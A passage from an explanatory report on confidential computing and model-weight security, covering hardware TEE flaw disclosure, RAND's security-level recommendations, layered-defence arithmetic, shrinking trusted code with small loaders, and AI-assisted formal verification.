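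Someone who rented an SEV-SNP machine in September 2025 was therefore relying on a product with at least two serious flaws that AMD knew about and the public didn't. Such overlaps should be common. If researchers publish λ flaws a year and each stays private for an average of T years, the number known but unpublished at a typical moment is about

λT.

Five of the SEV-SNP attacks described earlier became public in 2026: StackWarp, Fabricked, Staleus, Mior and Skyfall. At that rate, and with a private period of three to eight months, an estimated one to three flaws have been found but not yet published at any time. The estimate leaves out flaws that their finders never report, so it is closer to a minimum.

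Attestation does not help much before a flaw is published, because customers can reject old firmware only after learning that it is unsafe. Intel sent out the corrected TDX modules between September and December 2025, but planned to wait until after publication in February to begin the process that lets customers verify the update through attestation. Until then, customers had little reason to refuse a server whose operator had skipped the update.

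Delaying publication is still sensible, because fixes have to pass from the chip maker to server makers and then to operators. But in confidential computing, the operator is one of the parties the customer wants to keep out, and it often learns of a flaw before the customer does. Google rents out TDX machines, and its researchers knew for months how a host could take over some of them. There is no sign that anyone at Google misused this knowledge, but customers had to trust that nobody would.

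Some flaws are published before every fix is ready. The platform firmware fix for Mior was still due when the attack became public, and fixes for embedded chips were to follow. According to the summary of Kovacs, AMD expects to release some fixes for its November 2026 disclosures as late as 2027.

Someone who finds a flaw could also announce that it exists without saying what it is. Suppose a company reported a weakness in widely used cryptography but named no algorithm and withheld its method. Customers could not tell whether attestation signatures or memory encryption were affected. But they could ask their suppliers which algorithms the suppliers use and how quickly they could replace them, which is more than customers could do about Mior in September.

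### What RAND's experts recommended

Security experts may know about attacks that never become public. The US research organisation RAND interviewed 32 people for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study of how to prevent the theft of the most capable models. Fourteen worked at leading AI companies and six were government specialists in information security. The others were industry security experts, independent AI experts with experience at leading AI companies, and insider-threat specialists.

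In its study, RAND normally looked for public evidence that an attack had succeeded somewhere, but it also accepted an attack if several experts testified that real cases existed and the evidence was not public. It used this exception for a few advanced attacks by states. Readers can't check those cases, but testimony from several experts is better than a single anonymous claim.

RAND then asked the experts how feasible each attack would be for attackers of different strengths, showed them the draft scores and held workshops to discuss the scores. Most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong. The published scores are rough averages of informed opinion and are not based on measured failure rates.

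Support for confidential computing was nearly unanimous. RAND considered the versions for GPUs immature at the time, and it recommended the technology as one part of a larger system. RAND has five security levels, each matched to a stronger class of attacker. Level 4 is meant to withstand most ordinary operations by the most capable cyber organisations, and it sets three conditions for confidential computing:

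- The hardware needs physical protection.
- The keys that decrypt the weights must stay inside the TEE.
- The TEE may run only signed code that has passed an audit.

The first condition looks more important now, since the interposer attacks on DDR4 and DDR5 servers were published after the study. The second would prevent the theft in the AWS example, where the attacker uses a stolen administrator account. The third depends on the quality of the audit, because a signature shows who approved a program, but the program can still contain a flaw, as Apple's did.

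RAND's opinion about GPUs is now dated. Nvidia has since released Blackwell and a rack-scale system, and tuned software has removed much of the slowdown. But maturity also requires a thorough search for flaws by outsiders, and none of the four firmware reviews above covered a GPU.

The study is also limited to stolen weights, so it doesn't show that experts would trust a TEE with the clinic's patient records. It predates Mior and most of the other recent attacks. One co-author, Dan Lahav, was from Pattern Labs, which later wrote the confidential inference design with Anthropic, so the two publications shouldn't count as independent opinions, though they agree on a lot.

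### RAND's newer work

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the framework to the techniques and know-how used to build models. It defines five levels for these insights, in addition to the 2024 levels for weights. A company could aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights if it thinks thieves are more likely to go after the weights.

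TEEs are much less useful for protecting insights than for protecting weights. A developer can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but an idea about training may also be in documents, chat messages and employees' heads. The experts rated human spying and careless conversation as highly feasible routes for every class of attacker. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore rely mainly on compartmentalisation, which limits how many people know an insight in full. They also point out that stolen weights can reveal some of the techniques used to make them, so a TEE failure could expose both.

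A third RAND publication, *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, is less reliable on this subject. This short entry in a guide to AI security repeats a claim by the digital asset custodian Vaultody that hardware enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access". Intel and AMD don't promise that, and researchers have disproved it with parts costing $50. The entry lists products and further reading but sets no conditions like those in the 2024 study.

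### Why several independent layers

A defender can't patch a flaw they don't know about. RAND therefore wants several independent layers of protection around the most valuable weights, so that an attacker with a secret way past one layer still has to get past the others. Suppose there are n layers and the attacker has a probability q of holding a working secret flaw in each. If the layers are independent, the chance of getting through all of them is

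qⁿ.

With q = 30%, one layer fails 30% of the time, but three fail together only 2.7% of the time. (The 30% is invented.)

Layers often share a weakness, though. If there is also a probability s that one flaw defeats all of them at once, the chance becomes

s + (1 − s)qⁿ.

With s = 10%, the result for three layers rises from 2.7% to 12.4%, and adding more layers can't bring it below 10%. Two TEEs on the same type of processor are therefore a poor pair, since a single attack such as Mior could break both. A TEE and a locked rack are a better pair because a firmware bug doesn't give an attacker physical access to the rack.

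The formula also assumes that the attacker has to get through every layer. A second TEE around the model doesn't help if an attacker can use a stolen administrator account to get the key from the key service, because that attacker bypasses both TEEs.

Which layers are independent also depends on the attacker. RAND notes that the size of leading models makes theft easier to detect or prevent. If a data centre limits outgoing traffic from its model servers to 10 megabytes per second, copying 2,000 gigabytes of weights takes more than two days, which gives staff a chance to notice. The limit works well against a remote intruder who has used an unknown flaw to break the TEE but cannot change the network. It does nothing against the data centre's owner, who can remove the limit or take the disks.

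## How much trusted code is removed and what that is worth

RAND wants a TEE to run only audited code, but nobody can read millions of lines closely enough to be sure of them. Even with imperfect hardware, confidential computing can help by letting a model owner reduce how much code can read the weights, perhaps far enough that someone can check all of it.

### Why less code should help

*MicroHasTEE* (2026), a paper on a very small TEE system for Arm microcontrollers, notes that more code typically means more bugs. On an ordinary server, a bug in the hypervisor or the provider's management software could give an intruder the model's weights. With a TEE, the same bug gives the intruder control of the host, but the weights remain encrypted in memory.

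Removing the host from the trusted computing base is useful even if the cloud provider is honest. The Linux kernel document *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization* excludes the host because of its large attack surface, and adds that this doesn't imply the host is malicious.

The benefit also remains despite some hardware flaws. An attacker who took over a hypervisor could once read a virtual machine's memory directly, but Unmitigated Risk points out that the same attacker now also needs a side channel, a physical device or a break in the hardware's root of trust. To use invented numbers, suppose there is a 40% chance that someone takes over a host administrator's account this year, and a 20% chance that this person also has a working attack on the TEE. The chance of both is 8%, though a capable state is more likely than most attackers to have both. Anyone with an administrator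 account that controls the key service can still release the weights without attacking the TEE.

### What can still read the weights

The table lists who and what can read the weights or help someone else read them. The last setup is a small loader inside a hardware TEE.

| | Ordinary virtual machine | Confidential virtual machine | Small loader in a TEE | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's administrators | Yes | No | No | |
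| Host operating system and hypervisor | Yes | No | No | Millions of lines if based on Linux |
| Processor firmware | Yes | Yes, with TEE functions added | Yes, with TEE functions added | About 593,000 lines in one Arm version |
| Guest operating system | Yes | Yes | A minimal one, if any | Millions of lines |
| Model server and machine-learning libraries | Yes | Yes | Only the parts that compute on the weights | |
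| GPU driver and firmware | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
| Manufacturer's attestation keys | No | Yes, through forged reports | Yes, through forged reports | |
| Key service and whoever sets its policy | If the owner uses one | Yes | Yes | |

The figure of millions of lines comes from *Confidential VMs Explained* (Misono, Stavrakakis and colleagues, 2024), a study of SEV-SNP and TDX. *CCX* (2026) gives the size of the Arm firmware, including about 143,000 lines in a cryptography library. It also notes that AMD's security processor runs a separate operating system, which customers have to trust.

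With a confidential virtual machine, the customer no longer has to trust the host's software and staff, but must still trust nearly everything they install inside it. NVIDIA puts the whole model server there, for example vLLM or Triton. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a flaw in the Linux kernel, the container software Docker or a library such as PyTorch could endanger the TEE. Even a small network program inside the TEE can let an attacker in, because it has to interpret data that a hostile host sends.

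A small loader removes much more trusted code. Anthropic does not give a size for its own, so the 50,000 lines used below are an assumption. The signed programs that the loader runs on the accelerator to do the arithmetic also handle the weights. Anthropic may add safeguards to the loader, such as a limit on outgoing traffic or a rule that a safety classifier must approve each request with a signature. These could be worth having, but they would add trusted code.

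Published code sizes depend heavily on what the developers count. *MicroHasTEE* has 4,548 lines of its own code, but it relies on a base library of up to 13,258 more, and neither figure includes the C compiler or linker. *CCX*, which lets Arm machines run SGX programs, adds 4,462 lines to Arm's firmware. This increases the firmware by less than 1%, but the new code runs at the processor's highest privilege level, where a flaw can do the most damage. The count excludes the cryptography library because the firmware already contained it.

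### From lines of code to the chance of a flaw

Suppose each line has a small probability d of containing a flaw that an attacker could use to get the weights. If the lines are independent, the chance that L lines contain no such flaw is (1 − d)ᴸ. For small d this is almost exactly

P(no exploitable flaw) = e^(−dL).

The product dL is the expected number of flaws. The table uses an illustrative density of one flaw per 100,000 lines. Its last column adds a fixed probability h that the hardware fails, so the chance that both the code and the hardware hold is

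(1 − h)e^(−dL).

| Trusted lines | Expected flaws | Chance of no flaw in the code | Chance that code and hardware both hold, h = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 100 | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| 1 million | 10 | 0.005% | 0.004% |
| 50,000 | 0.5 | 61% | 49% |
| 5,000 | 0.05 | 95% | 76% |

At 10 million lines, the code is almost certain to fail. Cutting it to 50,000 gives it a somewhat better than even chance of not failing. But cutting code can't raise the last column above 80%, because the hardware risk remains. Once the loader is down to a few thousand lines, the owner would do better to reduce the hardware risk, for instance by locking the racks.

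If the host and the guest each have 10 million lines, a confidential virtual machine reduces the expected flaws from 200 to 100 by removing the host from the trusted code. The chance of having no flaws is still practically zero, but an attacker has to find a flaw and be able to reach it, which is harder if there are half as many. The formula also doesn't account for administrators, who can read an ordinary virtual machine's memory without exploiting any flaw. Most of the benefit of a confidential virtual machine comes from shutting out administrators and anyone who has stolen their accounts.

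The formula wrongly assumes that every line is equally risky. Misono and colleagues found that 54% of the published vulnerabilities related to SEV-SNP and TDX were in firmware, although firmware is a small part of the trusted code. This shows that a small privileged component can have many flaws, but not that firmware is worse than Linux overall, because their count would miss most ordinary Linux bugs.

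Intel's TDX module provides a rough check on the rate of one flaw per 100,000 lines. At that rate, the 34,862 lines that Intel added in version 1.5 should contain about 0.35 flaws. Google's review confirmed five flaws in the module, the worst of them in the new migration feature. Some of the five may have been in older code, but one per 100,000 lines still looks too low for code this intricate. At one per 10,000, a 50,000-line loader would have only a 0.7% chance of having no flaws, so the loader has to be simple as well as short.

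The density of exploitable flaws also depends on how good attackers are at finding them. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI is making vulnerabilities easier to find and exploit. If better tools double this density, the 50,000-line loader's chance of having no exploitable flaws falls from 61% to 37%.

Flaws aren't independent either, because they tend to cluster in badly written programs and a mistake in a shared library appears in every program that uses it. Suppose half of all loaders have 0.2 flaws per 100,000 lines and the other half have 1.8. The average is still one flaw per 100,000 lines, but the chance that a random 50,000-line loader has no flaws rises from 61% to 66%, because the flaws are concentrated in the bad half. A model owner who can tell good developers from bad ones gains more by doing so than the average flaw rate would lead them to expect.

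A leak can come from the program and the processor together, so the code's risk can't always be separated from the hardware's. For example, according to Unmitigated Risk, TDXRay reconstructed prompts word for word from a tokenizer's memory accesses, even though the tokenizer worked correctly and the memory encryption was not broken.

### The operating system inside the virtual machine

One objection to confidential virtual machines is that they remove the host's large operating system from the trusted code but keep another in the guest. The slides for *Gramine-TDX* (2024), a project to build a smaller guest, say that completely hardening and verifying such a system is "almost impossible".

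The guest may even have more exploitable flaws than before. An ordinary guest trusts its hypervisor, so a driver that mishandles unexpected replies from a device is merely unreliable. In a confidential virtual machine, the hypervisor may be malicious and send such replies on purpose. The WeSee attack did something similar with false interrupts. In the formula, L falls because the host's code is no longer trusted, but d rises for the code that remains.

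Intel's procedure for hardening a Linux guest under TDX starts with disabling complex features that the guest doesn't need and that accept data from the host, though Intel concedes that some are hard to disable. Developers then filter the remaining inputs, for example by permitting only a minimal set of requests between the guest and the hypervisor, and harden the code that handles them. The procedure reduces the number of lines of code an attacker can reach, which matters more than the total, but developers have to repeat the work as Linux changes.

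Replacing the guest's kernel is more drastic. The kernel in *Gramine-TDX* has a binary about 50 times smaller than a typical Linux kernel's, and it runs ordinary Linux programs unchanged. If a 10-million-line guest shrank by the same factor, it would have 200,000 lines, two expected flaws, and a 14% chance of having no flaws. That is a big improvement, but not enough to trust the system with a valuable model without further checks.

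Small guests suit AI less well than they suit simpler services. *Gramine-TDX* is for small, single-purpose programs, whereas a model server needs a GPU driver and large machine-learning libraries. Running these on a tiny kernel reduces the trusted code, but the driver and libraries remain part of it. To get near 50,000 lines, a team also has to move most of the model server out of the trusted part, as Anthropic's loader does. Splitting the model itself would shrink the trusted part too, but the secrecy of the weights would then depend on obfuscation methods that researchers keep breaking.

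### Closed firmware and concentrated trust

A customer can remove code from the guest but not from the processor's firmware, some of which is closed source. Google's reviewers had no source code for Intel's MCHECK, and even a careful audit of the loader can't reveal a flaw in MCHECK.

Leaving out the TEE doesn't avoid the need to trust closed firmware, because an ordinary server runs it too. But the TEE adds firmware of its own, such as the TDX module and AMD's SEV code, and the start-up attacks on SEV-SNP exploited this kind of addition. These flaws mostly help an attacker who already controls the host, and on an ordinary server that attacker could have read the weights without them.

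Misono and colleagues want manufacturers to open the firmware fully and rewrite it in a language such as Rust, which prevents many memory errors. Publishing the source helps only if outsiders can also confirm that the chip runs it. AMD and Intel have published important parts, and reviewers found flaws in them, which is a good argument for publishing the rest.

Researchers can also analyse a design without its code. *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* (2026) builds a mathematical model of AMD's technology from its specification. This can expose a mistake in the design, but it can't reveal that the real system lacks a barrier the model assumes is there, which is the flaw RMPocalypse exploited.

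Confidential computing also concentrates trust in a few manufacturers. *AMD SEV-SNP: A Confidential Computing Primer* (2026) lists what an SEV-SNP customer relies on: AMD's manufacturing, key management and security firmware, the underlying cryptography, and the host's commitment not to mount invasive physical attacks. It adds, "This is not zero trust." Customers who bought the product because they distrust the host must still trust it not to mount invasive physical attacks.

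Customers have always had to trust the chip maker to some extent, since its processor handles their data in plaintext. Attestation gives the manufacturer a new power, because whoever controls its signing keys can make a fake TEE look genuine to customers everywhere without touching their machines. These keys don't always stay secret. Unmitigated Risk reports that in March 2026 researchers extracted an SGX root key burned into the hardware of Intel's Gemini Lake chips.

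If 100 model owners each face a separate 1% chance of a breach this year, on average one of them will lose its weights. If all 100 instead depend on one manufacturer's key, which has a 1% chance of leaking, the average number of losses could still be one, but if the key leaked, all 100 would lose their weights together. A government worried about the theft of many powerful models at once should care a great deal about this difference, even if a single owner might not.

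Requiring attestation from two independent vendors, as Apple does for its most sensitive components on Google's machines, reduces this risk, while buying the processor, GPU and network from one company increases it. Unmitigated Risk advises customers to expect the root of trust to fail eventually and to change their secrets regularly, so that a broken key exposes only current ones. That works for passwords, but a thief who has decrypted last year's weights can still use the model after the owner changes the key.

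### The same reduction without a TEE

Perhaps the most serious objection is that a small loader doesn't require a TEE. Anthropic planned to run its loader in a separate virtual machine isolated by the hypervisor. A standard security chip called a trusted platform module (TPM) measures each stage of start-up, so the key service can check the measurements before releasing a key. This design prevents most of the model server's code from accessing the weights without encrypting the loader's memory.

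The hypervisor can be small too. Unmitigated Risk describes a certificate authority (a company that vouches for websites' identities) that keeps its signing key in an Amazon Nitro Enclave. The authority chose Nitro because the hypervisor is minimal and each enclave gets dedicated resources, which avoids many side channels. The post also suggests separate security devices for some jobs. A model owner could keep the wrapping key in one but couldn't run a large model there.

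I think this objection is half right.

The loader's design reduces the trusted code inside the virtual machine, and the TEE reduces it outside. A small loader is good design with or without a TEE, and on the model owner's own servers it may provide most of the benefit. On somebody else's host, however, the owner can't shrink the software or stop the operator from replacing a small hypervisor with a malicious one. The TEE is meant to prevent the host's software from accessing the weights, whatever its size.

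The two also work well together. Anthropic expects that a root of trust in the accelerator would make the trusted part significantly smaller, because the main processor would no longer need to read the weights.

### Proving a small program correct

A mathematical proof can cover every possible input to a program, while tests cover only the inputs somebody tries. The classic example of software verified this way is seL4, a small operating system kernel. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that seL4 has 8,700 lines of C and 200,000 lines of proof. Lim and colleagues estimate that the kernel took about two person-years to build and 20 to verify. Few companies would pay for that much work to verify a loader, and verifying a guest of 10 million lines was infeasible.

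AI has made such proofs much easier to produce. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that language models suit this work because a proof checker rejects their mistakes. The checker is a small program that developers have verified, so people can trust the result without reading the proof.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic did the work with a partner, Theorem. Lim and colleagues describe the method:

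1. The team takes a fuzz test, a short program that feeds a library random data to see whether it crashes.
2. It compiles the test and the library into one program for RISC-V, an open processor design. Added checks turn invalid memory accesses into crashes.
3. Software combines this program with formal models of the processor and Linux to produce a theorem, roughly that the program never crashes.
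4. Claude writes a proof, and a checker called Rocq accepts or rejects it. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library and proves the theorem for the corrected version.

The proofs cover 239 fuzz tests and every input smaller than 64 megabytes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the work took a few weeks and uncovered hundreds of bugs. A model owner can therefore realistically demand proofs for the libraries that a loader uses to unpack files or interpret messages from the host.

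But each proof covers only the way its fuzz test uses the library. In Lim and colleagues' example of a file reader, the test opens a file, reads from it once and closes it, and the proof shows that this never crashes. If another program opens a 64-byte file and reads 40 bytes twice, only 24 bytes remain for the second read, but the library compares the request with the full 64 and allows it. It reads 16 bytes too many, and in a loader those bytes might belong to a decryption key. For 29 libraries, Lim and colleagues have written broader tests that generate every legal sequence of calls, and have published them as challenges for others to prove.

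A proof that a loader never crashes would also not show that it keeps the weights secret. A loader that copied every weight to the network could run perfectly. The owner needs a different theorem, which in simplified form compares two possible sets of weights, W₁ and W₂, given the same prompts x:

answers(W₁, x) = answers(W₂, x) ⇒ host's view(W₁, x) = host's view(W₂, x)

If both sets would give users the same answers, the host must not be able to tell which one the loader holds. The proof can rule out leaks through the timing and size of messages only if the "view" includes them.

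Even one of the most impressive recent proofs lacks that kind of property. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used AI agents to verify xv6, a small Unix-like kernel of 6,657 lines. The work took 102 days and 1.6 million lines of proof, and uncovered 11 bugs. They proved that ordinary programs cannot corrupt the kernel's memory, but not that one program's data cannot leak to another.

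Their pace roughly shows why size still matters. If the time needed grew in proportion to the code, a 50,000-line loader would take about two years and a 10-million-line guest about 420 years. Both figures are probably too high, because the 102 days included building the tools, and a company could run many more agents at once. Larger programs may eventually become acceptable as proofs get easier to produce. But people would still have to decide what each part should do and state it correctly, which gets harder as a program gains features.

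Both projects used RISC-V, while Intel and AMD servers use x86, which is harder to model. Verification for x86 is catching up, however. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof covering the complete behaviour of a Linux process running an x86 program. A full proof for an AI loader would also have to cover the programs it runs on the GPU.

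*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) emphasises that a checked proof holds only relative to its model and specification. The model can be wrong. For example, Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a bug in the standard formal description of RISC-V that they relied on. A proof about a loader on SEV-SNP would assume that the host can't read the loader's memory, and Mior broke that assumption. A proof can bring dL in the formula above close to zero, but it doesn't change h.
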